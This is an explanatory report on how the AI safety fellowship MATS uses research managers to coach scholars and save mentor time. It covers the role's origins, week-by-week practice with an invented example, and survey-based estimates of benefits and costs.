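# How MATS uses research managers to coach scholars and save mentor time

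## Why MATS created the role of research manager

MATS is a research fellowship for people entering AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Each newcomer, called a scholar (MATS now says "fellow"), works full-time on a research project for about three months under an established researcher, called a mentor. A mentor or mentor team and its scholars make up a stream. The name used to stand for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, but according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, it now stands for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security.

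During the main phase of ten to twelve weeks, most scholars work in Berkeley or London and meet their mentor about once a week. They can then apply to continue their projects more independently in an extension phase of six to twelve months. In recent cohorts, about 80% of those who applied for the extension were accepted. MATS has roughly 300 fellows a year and is growing, according to its September job advertisement, *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026). It moved to three cohorts a year in 2026 and planned its largest cohort yet for that summer, with 120 scholars and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. The autumn cohort finished on 4 December, and the next begins in January 2027.

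MATS was much smaller when it created the research manager role, with 63 scholars and twenty-odd mentors in its Winter 2023-24 cohort. A research manager is a MATS employee who meets scholars every week, helps them plan and get unstuck, and keeps their mentor informed, while the mentor remains in charge of the research. MATS's reasons for funding the role start with its belief about what limits the whole programme.

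### Mentor time as the constraint

MATS first picks its mentors and decides how many scholars each may have, then lets the mentors choose among the applicants. In the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (2024), Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, who all worked on the programme, repeated a line from MATS's earlier account of its strategy: "our limiting constraint is mentor time". MATS would therefore rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one who would use up a mentor's time. That winter it admitted about 15% of 429 applicants.

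The median scholar reported communicating with their mentor for two hours a week, and the mean was three hours. At the median rate, a mentor with four scholars spends a full working day on this every week.

Rocket and colleagues asked the mentors what they gave up to mentor, and 95% said that taking one more scholar would have slowed their own projects. When asked how they would have spent the winter without MATS, 74% said that mentoring took time from the same projects they pursued outside the programme. The other 26% would have spent some of the time on projects they couldn't fit in while mentoring. MATS had chosen these mentors partly because it thought their research would reduce catastrophic risk from AI, so supervision took time from work that MATS itself considered valuable.

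These figures are weaker evidence than they look. About twenty mentors answered, so 95% means all but one. Most busy professionals would also say that another commitment means giving up something else, so the answers show that mentors' time is valuable, but not that MATS runs out of it first. That winter MATS ran out of money first and could not afford as many scholars as its mentors wanted. Rocket and colleagues listed both scholar funding and mentor time as bottlenecks.

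Evidence from outside the programme better supports the belief that mentors' time is scarce. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders across AI safety, and concluded that organisations lacked senior researchers who could mentor and supervise junior ones. A good fundraising year can end a shortage of money, but senior researchers take much longer to develop. It therefore seems reasonable to treat their time as scarcer than money over the long run, even if it was not the main constraint in every cohort.

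### Scholar Support and its two gaps

MATS first tried to save mentors time with a coaching service called Scholar Support, which it introduced in the Winter 2022-23 cohort. By the following summer, the service had five coaches. The *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil et al.) reports that coaches used one-to-one sessions to help scholars scope a project or choose between research directions, get more research done without exhausting themselves, weigh up careers, and communicate better with mentors and collaborators. The 28 scholars who left written feedback most often said they had found career advice and help with prioritising tasks useful.

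MATS created Scholar Support because mentors often had only an hour or two a week for each scholar, and technical questions filled that time. Good researchers are also not necessarily good career advisers or productivity coaches. Scholars had a reason to hide their difficulties from mentors, who would later evaluate them. Scholar Support therefore did not share what scholars told it with anyone who evaluated them, including mentors.

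One weakness of the coaching was that scholars had to ask for it. Of the 60 scholars that summer, 49 booked at least one session and 35 booked more than one. Ten scholars accounted for half of the 160 hours of coaching, or about eight hours each, against roughly two for everyone else who used the service. Those ten may have been the scholars who needed the most help, but coaches who wait for bookings cannot tell a scholar who is doing well from one who is stuck and has not noticed or would rather not say.

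The other weakness was that Scholar Support staff met with scholars and MATS's leadership, but not normally with mentors. Two scholars with the same mentor could also have different coaches. If both scholars were waiting for an answer to the same question, or had misread the mentor's plans in the same way, each coach would hear about it from only one of them and treat it as that scholar's individual problem.

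The strict confidentiality made this worse, and the coaches came to doubt the policy. Rocket and colleagues wrote in the summer retrospective that it plausibly left "too much value on the table". Mentors would benefit from knowing how their scholars were doing, and scholars would benefit from a coach who understood what the mentor wanted, particularly when the mentor's research direction changed halfway through the programme. The team planned to help most mentors manage their scholars' research in the coming winter, and to give them summaries with the scholars' consent.

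### The pilot with Ethan Perez

MATS first tried the new arrangement on one stream, during the extension phase of autumn 2023. The mentor was Ethan Perez, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic who had joined MATS that summer. He worked with MATS's programme coordinator in London, where most of the extension scholars were working.

Each of Perez's scholars had a check-in with MATS staff every week, and attendance was compulsory. Scholar Support had mostly dealt with matters around the research, such as time management. The check-ins went straight to the research, with the same four questions each time:

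- how the project was going;
- what was holding it up most;
- whether the scholar's use of computing power, or need for it, had changed;
- whether the scholar had any feedback for Perez.

The manager then summarized the answers in a weekly report to Perez on each scholar's progress and obstacles.

This simple procedure dealt with both of Scholar Support's gaps. Nobody had to decide whether a problem was bad enough to book a session. One person, who was in regular contact with the mentor, heard from every scholar in the stream, so a difficulty that several of them shared would come up several times in the same week. The fourth question also let scholars send feedback to the mentor, such as a request for more frequent meetings or clearer instructions, through a third party whose job included passing it on.

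Rocket and colleagues quote Perez as saying that the notes were adding "almost all of the value of my 1:1 check-ins", and that he only wished they had begun sooner. MATS therefore decided to replace Scholar Support with research management for most purposes, beginning with the Winter 2023-24 cohort.

The pilot was a small trial on which to base such a big decision. Perez was the only mentor in it and had helped to run it, and Rocket and colleagues report only his opinion, with no comparison stream and no feedback from his scholars. The pilot also took place in the extension phase, when mentors usually see their scholars less often, so a weekly report told him more than it would have in the main phase, when mentor and scholar talk every week anyway. But MATS's coaches had already identified the same problems from their side, and a weekly conversation with four questions takes little effort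 to try and can easily be dropped.

The change reached more people. Of the 56 scholars who completed the final winter survey, 92% had met a research manager at least once, while 82% of the summer's scholars had booked Scholar Support. Some winter mentors still did not use the service, and one told MATS they were not sure what it involved for a mentor. MATS says research managers now meet weekly with "most fellows and mentors".

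### Why a separate person

A mentor could ask those four questions too. MATS has several reasons for giving the job to someone else, and some are stronger than others.

The most general reason is comparative advantage, the economist's point that people should specialise in whatever they give up least to do. Even a mentor who is better than the research manager at planning a project should leave the planning alone if few other people can give the mentor's technical advice and many could run a planning session. In the winter retrospective, Rocket and colleagues add that this holds even for mentors who would gladly do it all, since their own research may be a better use of the time. One mentor that winter said that the research manager knew what MATS's required reports should look like and helped the scholar structure them, so the mentor, who was short of time, only had to deal with the content.

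How much mentor time coaching saves depends on what the mentor would have done otherwise, and the evidence on that is mixed. In summer 2023, MATS asked users of Scholar Support how much of its value their mentor could have provided, given the time. Half said some of it, 35% said little or none, and 15% said nearly all. But 55% also thought their mentor probably or definitely would not have given them more time if asked. Coaches gave those scholars help they would otherwise have gone without, rather than saving their mentors time. Both are good outcomes, but an estimate of the benefits should not count the same hour of coaching as both.

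MATS has since divided the work much further. *What I like about MATS and research management*, by a MATS research manager, describes mentors and scholars who by default meet for half an hour a week and talk only about the research, although MATS tells applicants to expect at least an hour. The work can also be divided without a dedicated manager. In one biosecurity stream in MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the mentor expects each scholar to work closely with a postdoctoral researcher or PhD student from the mentor's own group, who gives feedback about once a week. A mentor with a large laboratory may already have somebody who knows the subject and can do part of a research manager's job.

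The argument that scholars are reluctant to admit problems to their mentors is harder for MATS to make, because the new role undercuts part of it. In the winter cohort, entry to the extension phase depended on the mentor's endorsement, the grade for a written research plan and whether the scholar had found outside funding. A mentor's opinion may reach outside funders as well, so scholars had good reason not to tell a mentor that they had lost three weeks. Scholar Support addressed this by keeping what scholars said confidential. A research manager writes to the mentor every week, so that confidentiality has largely gone, and a cautious scholar could reasonably hold back from the manager too.

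Research managers probably also make it easier for scholars to raise problems. Asking for help can look like weakness, but when every scholar in a stream has the same meeting by default, attending doesn't suggest that a scholar is struggling. The manager can also put a complaint more tactfully than a nervous scholar would. One mentor switched from group meetings to individual ones after the research manager passed on scholars' feedback. Another said the weekly meetings brought up small doubts and dissatisfactions that the mentor would probably have missed or caught much later. Scholars must have told their managers at least some things they had not told their mentors. For more sensitive matters, such as a conflict with a mentor or a mental health problem, MATS had a separate community manager and aimed to keep that support apart from evaluation where appropriate.

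A mentor in another city cannot see that a scholar has stopped coming to the office, or that two scholars in the stream have stopped talking to each other. A research manager in the building can notice these things and summarize them for the mentor in a few lines. One winter scholar with a remote arrangement recalled that towards the end they met their mentor once a week for 20 to 30 minutes, and spent most of it giving an update. If the mentor had read a written report beforehand, they would have had much of that time for advice. This benefit depends on the manager being on site, and it is smaller when the mentor works near the scholars.

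The last and most ambitious argument is that research managers could let the programme grow without finding more mentors, because a mentor who spends less time on each scholar could take more of them. A fifth of the winter mentors said that an additional scholar would have taken time from the ones they already had, so mentor time was a real limit for them. Some mentors that winter got the number of scholars they wanted, and two got more, but most had fewer than they had asked for because MATS could not pay for more. Saving time for that majority could not have created more places. Rocket and colleagues acknowledge this and present the growth as a benefit for better-funded cohorts in the future. Freeing up money did create places, since cutting the scholars' stipend from $40 to $30 an hour let MATS admit about 18 more people.

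Even with ample funding, research management seems to save most mentors too little time to take on another scholar. The median mentor credited it with four extra productive hours over the ten weeks, while a scholar at the median rate needs about twenty hours of a mentor's attention in that time. Supervising one more scholar would therefore take the combined savings of five such mentors. Mentors with many scholars may save much more than the median, and they are the most likely to be near their limit, so research management could still help them supervise more scholars.

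MATS doesn't seem to have grown by giving each mentor more scholars. The winter cohort had about three scholars per mentor, and the plan for summer 2026 had 1.2, although some of the hundred mentors in that plan share streams and supervise projects jointly. According to MATS's September advertisement, research management capacity is now one of the constraints on how many scholars each mentor can have, along with funding, offices and housing.

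## What a research manager does, week by week

A research manager spends about 90 minutes a week on each scholar, according to *About my Job*, Cameron Holmes's account of working as a MATS research manager in London in 2025. About 30 minutes are for a one-to-one meeting and about 60 are for follow-up. At that rate, six scholars take nine hours a week and ten take fifteen. MATS's *Research Manager*, an advertisement for posts that start in January 2027, lists a 40-hour working week.

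These totals understate the workload. Holmes calls the follow-up "lumpy" because a scholar may need nothing one week and comments on a whole paper the next, and scholars aiming for the same conference will all want comments at once. Ten scholars who each needed three hours in the week before a deadline would fill most of the manager's week. Managers also work with mentors and on MATS's own projects, which for Holmes included planning events and looking for office space. By the time of writing, Holmes was also supervising other managers, had half as many scholars as before, and spent less than half the week on research management. The estimate also draws mostly on the extension phase, so it is only a rough guide to the main phase.

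### Who decides what

The mentor decides which research question is worth pursuing, whether a method is sound and what to try next. The manager works with the scholar on "literally everything else", according to *Advice for budding research managers/coaches after 6 months at MATS*, whose author also wrote *What I like about MATS and research management*. This means planning, holding scholars to their goals, communication with the mentor, conflicts, career plans and logistics such as computing accounts and expenses. Scholars decide how much of this help to use.

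Research managers sometimes contribute to the research itself. Holmes sometimes commented on research directions and experiments ("pseudo-mentorship" in the account), and had more opportunity to do so in the extension phase. According to MATS's advertisement, managers may give feedback on papers or join a research team in a supporting role, and some have become co-authors.

Managers also have different strengths. Holmes and colleagues described theirs by dividing 15 points among the main parts of the job. Holmes put six into people management, four into research supervision, three into project management and two into life coaching, and says that others divided theirs very differently. Two scholars in the same cohort may therefore get different help.

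The main risk of a loose boundary between the manager's role and the mentor's is that a scholar ends up with two supervisors who disagree. The mentor will notice this when the scholar arrives with a new plan they have never discussed. A manager can avoid the problem by phrasing any opinion about the research as a question for the scholar to take to the mentor.

### The first meeting

The manager first has to find out what kind of help the scholar wants, because this varies a lot. In the winter 2023-24 survey by Rocket and colleagues, one scholar valued help with setting goals and changing plans, and another valued help with setting up cloud computing. An experienced researcher working alone wanted ideas for a required research plan and thought the rest of the meetings were not a great use of time. It makes sense to ask scholars directly what help they want, what has gone wrong in their earlier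 projects, and what they want to have by the end: a paper, a job, or a better idea of whether research suits them.

The manager also needs to know how the mentor works before agreeing on goals. Boyd Kane, in *MATS 9 retrospective and advice* (2026), describes a stream whose mentors had scholars spend about five of the twelve weeks exploring ideas and running small experiments before choosing a project. Kane had the impression that most other streams took two weeks at most. "Choose a project by the end of week two" would be a sensible first goal in those streams but not in Kane's.

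Once that is settled, the manager and scholar can work backwards from the final goal to the research plan due at the halfway point, and then to the first week.

### The weekly meeting

The four questions from the pilot with Ethan Perez still make a good outline for a meeting: progress, the main obstacle, computing needs and feedback for the mentor. Holmes also used the half-hour to ask about well-being, look for weaknesses in proposed experiments, set goals for the next week and prepare the scholar for the mentor meeting. Some scholars also wanted daily updates.

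A manager's follow-up questions matter a lot, because scholars often don't give the real reason when first asked what is holding them up. One winter scholar said their manager kept asking until they had worked out exactly what was slowing the scholar down, and in the process the scholar realised they were almost constantly short of sleep. Another said their manager encouraged them to do things they were putting off, then checked that they had done them.

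Checking only works if the goal is specific, such as sending the mentor a draft of the results by Thursday. A scholar can always claim to have met a goal like "make progress on the paper." If the same goal comes back for a third week, it is probably too big, waiting on someone else, or something the scholar doesn't really believe in. The manager should find out which before setting it again.

Compulsory meetings reach scholars who would never have booked one, but they also take time from those who don't need them, like the experienced researcher. Ten weekly half-hour meetings take five hours, while scholars who used the opt-in Scholar Support in summer 2023 spent an average of 3.4 hours in its meetings, according to the *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*. It seems best to keep the meeting compulsory but let it be short, since Holmes found that a brief weekly progress check was enough for some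 scholars. But a manager should be careful about shortening it just because a scholar has little to say. If the mentor is also hearing little and no drafts are appearing, the scholar may be stuck.

### An invented example

Suppose that a scholar called Dana, who is invented, is in the fourth week of the main phase. She is testing whether training a language model to flatter its users also makes it less truthful about plain facts. She has trained six versions of the model and the results point in different directions. She wants to settle the matter with a much larger run, which would cost $3,000, but her computing budget is $2,000 a week. (MATS allowed $1,000 per scholar per week in early 2026 and planned to double it for the next cohort, according to Kane, who with a teammate asked for another $3,000 on top.)

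When the manager asks what is holding her up, Dana says it is the lack of compute. The manager knows little about training language models, but asks Dana what she would expect to see if flattery makes the model less truthful, and what she would expect if it doesn't. Dana realises that she might see a drop in truthfulness either way, because any extra training could cause one. She has no comparison model with the same amount of training on ordinary answers, and the $3,000 run would have lacked one too.

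The manager then asks for the cheapest test that could distinguish between the two explanations. Dana thinks she could do it with a smaller model and 200 questions for about $300. They agree that she will write half a page by Tuesday on which results would count for and against her idea, and run the small test by Thursday. She will ask for more compute only if the result is clear enough to justify the larger run. The manager will read the half-page and find out how long a compute request takes, so that Dana doesn't lose a week waiting for one.

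Which comparison model to use is a research question, so it goes to the mentor. The manager sends this note the day before their meeting:

> **Dana, week 4.** Six training runs finished, with mixed results. The current design can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of extra training. Dana plans to run a $300 test with a comparison model by Thursday. **Is a model with the same amount of training on ordinary answers the right comparison?** If the test works, she will request compute for a $3,000 run. Your comments on drafts before meetings would also help her.

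Dana also mentioned that she was working past midnight most days and worrying about her place in the extension phase. The manager leaves both out of the note and comes back to them the following week. The mentor has read the note, so they can spend the meeting on the choice of comparison without first hearing about all six runs.

### How hard to push

Dana's manager found the flaw by asking two awkward questions. Holmes found this part of the job harder than being supportive, and had to make a conscious effort to push back. Holmes warns that too much encouragement and too little criticism early in a project can lead a scholar to run experiments that teach them nothing. Holmes also found that a manager can often help without deep technical understanding of the work, by getting the scholar to think about priorities, collaborators and what they are unsure of.

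A manager can also push too hard. One who knows the subject less well than the scholar may talk them out of an unusual idea that the mentor had good reasons to like. Managers should therefore press hardest on questions that need no special expertise, such as what result would change the plan, what the scholar could drop if time runs short, and whether someone else is already doing the same thing. The last question is easy to forget. Kane avoided two dead ends because other scholars happened to mention over dinner that people were already pursuing those ideas. A manager who follows several projects can make a point of asking around about such overlap.

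It is also better to push scholars early, because changing direction sets a project back a few days in week two but may ruin it in week nine.

If a manager has been too gentle, the scholar will have several busy weeks without any result that changes what they do next. The manager should then ask the scholar, before the next experiment, how each possible result would change their next step. If the manager has been too forceful, the scholar may change the plan after each meeting with the manager and change it back after each meeting with the mentor. In that case, all three should meet and agree on the plan.

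### What the manager passes on

MATS had planned to get scholars' consent for what managers told mentors. Holmes instead describes removing anything sensitive from the notes before passing them on, which leaves the manager to decide what counts as sensitive, and the manager may guess wrong. For example, a scholar might be comfortable with their mentor knowing they had been ill, but very unhappy if the mentor heard they were thinking of leaving the field.

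Showing scholars the note before sending it solves most of this. When a private problem affects the work, the manager can usually tell the mentor what they need to know, such as that the draft will be three days late, without giving the reason.

The manager also works for MATS, which is harder to deal with. *Advice for budding research managers/coaches* describes managers helping MATS track patterns among scholars and how engaged they are. Mentors are not MATS staff, so the manager often represents MATS when there is a problem between a mentor and a scholar, as Kane points out. In London, managers took difficult cases to a senior manager, and the team met weekly to discuss anonymised examples. These meetings probably improve the advice scholars get, but in a cohort of a few dozen people it may not be hard to guess who an example is about. MATS's leadership also decides who enters the extension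 phase.

A manager therefore can't honestly promise to keep everything private. It is better to explain at the first meeting what goes to the mentor, what goes to MATS and what the manager will normally keep private. A scholar who stays cheerful and vague for weeks while others in the stream mention problems may be worried about who will hear. The manager can ask about that directly and suggest talking to someone outside the stream, such as MATS's community manager.

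A note so cautious that it leaves out every difficulty is no use to the mentor. One winter mentor liked getting updates from someone other than the scholar, as a check on anything the scholar hadn't told them. Another wished their manager had asked more actively for their view of the scholars, which suggests that managers should also use the weekly note to ask mentors for information.

### Who should write the report

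A commenter on the winter retrospective thought managers should gradually stop writing these reports and help scholars write their own. Scholars would then learn to "manage up", meaning to keep a supervisor informed and get what they need from that person. The commenter considered this one of the most important soft skills for success in research.

Laura Vaughan, who co-wrote the retrospective, agreed that the skill was important and said it was a main focus of MATS's training for its managers. But she was against spending much of the main phase on it, because scholars had only ten weeks to finish a research project and could learn general skills elsewhere, while time with an expert mentor was harder to find. She suggested a workshop towards the end, or practice during the extension.

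Another reply described a compromise in which the manager who had written the reports for Perez used to have scholars edit them before they went out. The manager also spent a fair amount of time helping scholars prepare for meetings with their supervisors. Editing a short note takes a few minutes, gives the scholar some practice and lets them object to anything they want kept private. If scholars wrote the whole report, the mentor would lose the second opinion that makes it useful. Editing therefore seems better for the main phase, and scholars can write more of the reports once they are working more independently.

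### Research plans and talks

Halfway through the main phase in winter 2023-24, each scholar had to hand in a research plan. It described the risk from AI that motivated the work, how the research might reduce that risk, and a project with specific goals. The managers ran a workshop and office hours to help scholars with the plans. Ten former scholars graded them, and the median score was 76 out of 100. Many scholars reused parts of their plans in grant applications. The phase ended with a two-day symposium where scholars gave ten-minute talks. They could practise beforehand with MATS staff and at weekly sessions of short talks.

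The format has since changed. According to MATS, several teams at the March 2026 symposium gave talks based on their mid-programme research plans, and every scholar contributed to a poster session.

A scholar under pressure may fill in the research plan as a form and then forget it. The manager will notice when the weekly goals no longer relate to the plan. They should then either change the goals or rewrite the plan, depending on whether the mentor still supports the original direction. Some winter mentors saw the benefit of up-to-date plans. One said that scholars sometimes came to meetings with a sensible plan for the rest of the programme and were very aware of the deadlines.

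### The extension phase and what comes after

MATS studied how research management worked in the April to July 2024 extension phase, which had 36 scholars. Sixteen answered a survey near the end, and 18 took part in a follow-up about five months later.

MATS concluded that research management was more helpful in this phase than in the main phase, largely because mentors were less involved and scholars had to be more independent. The managers' work moved towards papers and conference deadlines, including one in late May, less than two months after the phase began. Scholars tended to concentrate on their immediate task, so MATS thought many would benefit from a manager who worked backwards from such deadlines. In one case, new scholars were extending a former scholar's work, but nobody had put them in touch at the start. An early introduction could have saved the new scholars several weeks.

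Junior scholars with little experience of being managed were often unsure what to ask for, so an open offer like "Let me know if you need anything" was little help to them. MATS decided that managers should be more direct with these scholars and show them examples of how others had used the service. A manager could, for instance, offer to go through a paper outline on Friday and see whether that helps.

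Some scholars also asked for managers to be more proactive, so that nobody would "fall through the cracks". The first survey probably understates this problem. Nearly half of the scholars worked remotely, but most of the 16 who responded had worked from the London office, where a manager could easily find them. A manager with remote scholars should keep the weekly meeting fixed and follow up quickly if someone misses it.

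Career planning also takes more of the manager's time near the end. Kane advises newcomers to the field not to apply for jobs during the main phase, because applications and interview preparation would take at least a day a week, and a strong project and a good reference from the mentor are worth more. The extension leaves more time for job applications. But three of the 18 scholars in the 2024 follow-up were unemployed five months after the extension ended, and MATS found that a common problem was having no good alternative when the first plan failed. Managers had nudged scholars about their careers but had no set process for doing so.

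Kane's advice is about when to apply, but a scholar can plan well before then. In the last weeks of the main phase, the manager can ask what the scholar will do if their first choice turns them down, and whether a visa or a gap in their skills could rule it out. The manager also needs to know the rules of MATS's own extension. One winter mentor had to contact the staff who assessed applications because the research manager couldn't answer the scholar's questions. Once the extension begins, applications can go into the weekly goals alongside the research, with time set aside for reading drafts and practising interviews.

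## What the surveys show about output and mentor time

Few MATS alumni seem to think of a research manager first when they look back on what helped their careers. In the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked its alumni what had made the programme useful to them, and 123 replied. Of these, 32 named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a reference from their mentor. Only 13 named one-to-one support from MATS staff, according to MATS's analysis of the replies. That category probably includes help from community managers and the old Scholar Support coaches, and some respondents took part before MATS had research managers. MATS also warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply.

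MATS ran the survey with the most detailed questions about research managers at the end of the Winter 2023-24 cohort, so its figures are more than two and a half years old.

### The Winter 2023-24 answers

Of the 63 scholars, 56 completed the survey. The totals imply that about 15 mentors answered the questions on research management. MATS asked both groups how likely they were to recommend research management, how much more they had accomplished because of it, and how many extra productive hours it had given them. It also asked what size of grant would have been worth as much to them as all their meetings with the research manager (the "grant equivalent"). The table compares the results with those that Rocket, Gil and colleagues reported for Scholar Support one cohort earlier in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*.

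| | Scholar Support, scholars, summer 2023 | Research management, scholars, winter 2023-24 | Research management, mentors, winter 2023-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of recommending it (mean, out of 10) | 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.7 |
| Net promoter score | +28 | +23 | +7 |
| Extra work accomplished, median (mean) | not reported | 10% (14%) | 10% (12%) |
| Extra productive hours, median (mean) | 8 (22) | 10 (21) | 4 (8.9) |
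| Grant equivalent, median (mean) | $750 ($3,705) | $1,000 ($1,711) | $3,000 ($5,900) |

People tend to rate services generously, so an average of 7.9 is less impressive than it sounds. The net promoter score, which is meant to correct for this, is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or below. Among scholars, it was +23 for research management and +74 for MATS as a whole. The mentors' score was +7, which means that those who answered 9 or 10 outnumbered those who answered 6 or below by about one person.

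Rocket and colleagues also asked scholars how much each part of the programme had contributed to its value. The median scholar said that research management contributed a small portion, as did seminars, workshops and discussion groups, while mentorship and the office each contributed a significant portion. One scholar who said research management contributed a small portion still called it "surprisingly useful" and wished they had had a research manager during their PhD. Research management mattered much more to a few scholars, including one whose manager helped resolve serious problems within their group.

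Mentors were more positive in their other answers. They rated the time they spent with their research manager at 7.3, on a scale where 5 meant about as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. One mentor wanted a different manager, and all the others wanted to keep the one they had. But MATS paid for the managers, so mentors could keep one for free.

Scholars don't seem to have valued the new service much more than the old one. The median gain works out to one productive hour a week in both cohorts, given that the summer programme lasted eight weeks and the winter one ten. But Scholar Support's figures come only from scholars who chose to book a session. The winter totals imply that nearly everyone who completed the survey answered, including scholars who might never have asked for coaching. Getting the same median from this broader group is a modest success. The case for replacing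 Scholar Support therefore depends mostly on reaching those extra scholars and on helping mentors.

### How much mentor time it saved

The median mentor reported saving four hours over ten weeks, or 24 minutes a week. The mean was higher, at 8.9 hours, or 53 minutes a week, because a few mentors reported much larger savings. The survey question left mentors to decide whether to subtract the time they spent talking to the research manager. A mentor who reported the median saving but forgot to subtract a weekly half-hour meeting with the manager would have lost six minutes a week overall.

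As with Scholar Support, much of the benefit was extra help for scholars, not time saved for mentors. When MATS asked mentors whether they would have spent the time to give the same help themselves, 57% said probably not, 36% said probably and 7% said almost certainly, which would fit eight, five and one of 14 mentors. One mentor said the manager had given the scholars' projects some useful structure that the mentor hadn't quite had the ability or time to provide.

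MATS also asked scholars, as it had in summer 2023, whether their mentor could and would have given the same help as their research manager. Four scholars, about 7%, thought their mentor would probably or certainly have stepped in and done a better job. These four may have been worse off if their mentor left such matters to the manager. In contrast, one scholar whose mentor knew the project only in outline said they still got enough guidance from their research manager and other scholars.

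The survey may also understate the time saved. A mentor who has always had a research manager doesn't know how many planning questions and scheduling problems would otherwise have reached them. If the half-hour mentor meetings described in *What I like about MATS and research management* are possible only because managers do the rest, the schedule already includes the saving, and mentors won't report it as extra hours.

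Even so, the reported savings alone would not usually justify a manager's time. At Holmes's estimate of 90 minutes per scholar per week, a manager spends 45 hours over ten weeks on a stream of three scholars. The stream's mentor saves four hours at the median and about nine at the mean. The savings therefore justify the manager's time only if an hour of the mentor's time is worth between five and eleven hours of the manager's. That may be true for a few very senior researchers, but for most streams the scholars have to benefit too.

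### Ten hours, or 10%

The scholars' own estimates are hard to reconcile. The ten extra hours they reported are a 2.5% increase on the about 400 hours a full-time scholar works in ten weeks, but the median scholar also reported accomplishing 10% more.

One explanation is that managers mostly help scholars choose better work, which doesn't require more hours. A scholar who drops a flawed experiment in week four may get much further by week ten without working any longer. Some support for this comes from Lynette Bye, the productivity coach who devised the questions on hours and grants. In a survey for the *Effective Altruism Coaching 2020 Annual Review*, clients cited help with prioritising more than twice as often as help with working more.

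Another explanation is that few people have 40 productive hours in a week. Bye's clients reported an average of 97 productive hours a month before coaching, or about 22 a week. If MATS scholars were similar, ten extra hours over ten weeks would be an increase of about 4.5%, which would explain only part of the gap. The mentors' answers have a similar problem. Four hours is 1% of a mentor's full-time work over ten weeks, but about 7% of the time they would spend communicating with three scholars for two hours each a week. Mentors who reported accomplishing 10% more "during MATS" may have been thinking only of their mentoring.

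People may also be unable to estimate these things well. Bye's clients reported gaining 25 hours a month, about 26% on the earlier average, and accomplishing 30% more. Those two percentages are close, even though Bye's clients named prioritising as the main benefit. If better priorities had added a lot beyond the extra hours, the second percentage should have been much higher than the first. People may form a general impression of how helpful a coach was and then convert it into whatever unit the survey uses. Ten is also a convenient guess, whether in hours or per cent.

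Bye tried to check the estimates using 24 clients' reports of their total productive hours before and after coaching. The average increase was 28 hours a month, close to the 25 that clients estimated directly. But individual changes ranged from a loss of 40 hours to a gain of 130, and only two clients had tracked their time. The similar averages make it less likely that clients invented the gain, but they don't show that coaching caused it.

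Better direction probably explains some of the gap for MATS scholars. But I would not use the 10% figure in any important calculation, because a respondent could easily have written 5% or 20% on another day.

### What it costs

The grant equivalents allow a rough comparison of the benefits with the cost. Scholars' answers add up to $95,810 and mentors' to $88,000, for a total of $183,810. In its October 2026 advertisement, MATS offers research managers $130,000 to $180,000 a year in Berkeley and £85,000 to £130,000 in London. Senior managers can earn up to $200,000 or £150,000. Ten weeks of a research manager's salary in Berkeley is about $25,000 to $35,000, so the total would pay five to seven managers for that period.

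MATS paid less at the time and employed managers for longer than the ten-week main phase. For the Winter 2024-25 cohort, it offered $44 to $62 an hour for about 40 hours a week, from early December to mid-April. Over those 17 working weeks, each manager would cost about $30,000 to $42,000, so the total would pay for four to six managers.

The total also depends heavily on a few large answers. If every scholar had given the median answer of $1,000 and each of 15 mentors the median of $3,000, the total would have been $101,000.

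| Value placed on research management | Managers it would pay for, ten weeks at 2026 salaries | Managers it would pay for, 17 weeks at 2024-25 wages |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the actual answers, $183,810 | 5 to 7 | 4 to 6 |
| Everyone at the median, $101,000 | 3 to 4 | 2 to 3 |

Rocket and colleagues do not give the number of managers that winter. MATS had eight full-time staff around that time, according to its fundraising page. If five people did the job, as many as had worked for Scholar Support, the value based on the actual answers would roughly cover their wages, and the value based on the medians would cover about half. Neither comparison includes overheads such as office space, meals and health insurance. But managers could spend up to 10 to 15 hours a week on other projects, such as selecting applicants, so only part of their wages should count as a cost of research management.

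Asking about hypothetical grants may also exaggerate what people would give up for coaching. Bye's clients valued four coaching sessions as much as a grant of $6,857 on average, but said they would have paid an average of only $774 of their own money. Some of that difference comes from a few very large answers, of up to $100,000, and the median grant was about $1,000. Similarly, one scholar valued Scholar Support at $40,000 and confirmed that this was not a typo. A harder test would be to ask MATS scholars whether they would give up $1,000 of their stipend, which was about a twelfth of what a scholar on $30 an hour received for the main phase.

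A funder might reasonably pay more than the respondents would. The grant equivalents measure what the help was worth to scholars and mentors personally, and leave out any benefit to other people from better safety research. The effect on research output matters more to a funder.

### Another scholar's worth of work

In a recruitment post for MATS, senior research manager Daniel Filan estimated how much research management adds to scholars' output. Scholars on average estimated that they got 18% more done because of it. A manager with about six scholars would then add roughly the output of one more average scholar (6 × 18% = 108%). Filan called it "plausible but not obvious" that the numbers could be taken at face value.

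Filan does not name the survey behind the 18% figure, which is higher than the winter mean of 14% and so may come from a later cohort. Six scholars would together gain the equivalent of 0.84 of a scholar at 14%, or 0.6 at the winter median of 10%. The mean is the right figure for estimating a total, but a few extreme answers can change it a lot. In a comment on the post, one scholar credited their manager with improving their productivity and future prospects by more than 100%. If one scholar in six gained 100% and the other five gained nothing, the mean would be 17%.

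While raising money for the summer 2025 cohort, Ryan Kidd of MATS put the cost of admitting one more scholar at $35,000. At the wages MATS offered that winter, a manager cost about the same per cohort. If Filan's estimate is right, a manager adds as much output as an average scholar. The manager is then the better choice, because another scholar would need about 20 hours of a mentor's time and, as the next applicant on the list, might be somewhat weaker than average. If a manager adds only 0.6 of a scholar's output, the choice is much closer and depends on how scarce mentors are.

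Salaries have since risen by about 40%. With three cohorts a year, a Berkeley manager now costs $43,000 to $60,000 per cohort before overheads, although the same manager may also support scholars in the extension phase. The comparison would also need an up-to-date cost per scholar, since at least the computing budget has grown.

### Looking for an effect in the results

If research management made a large difference, it might show up in mentors' ratings of their scholars. On average, mentors rated their support for scholars continuing their research at 8.1 out of 10 both in summer 2023, before the change, and in the winter. Ratings of technical skill rose from 7.0 to 7.4, and of research judgement from 7.1 to 7.2. These differences are small, and MATS had also changed most of its mentors, lengthened the programme and begun testing some applicants' programming before admitting them.

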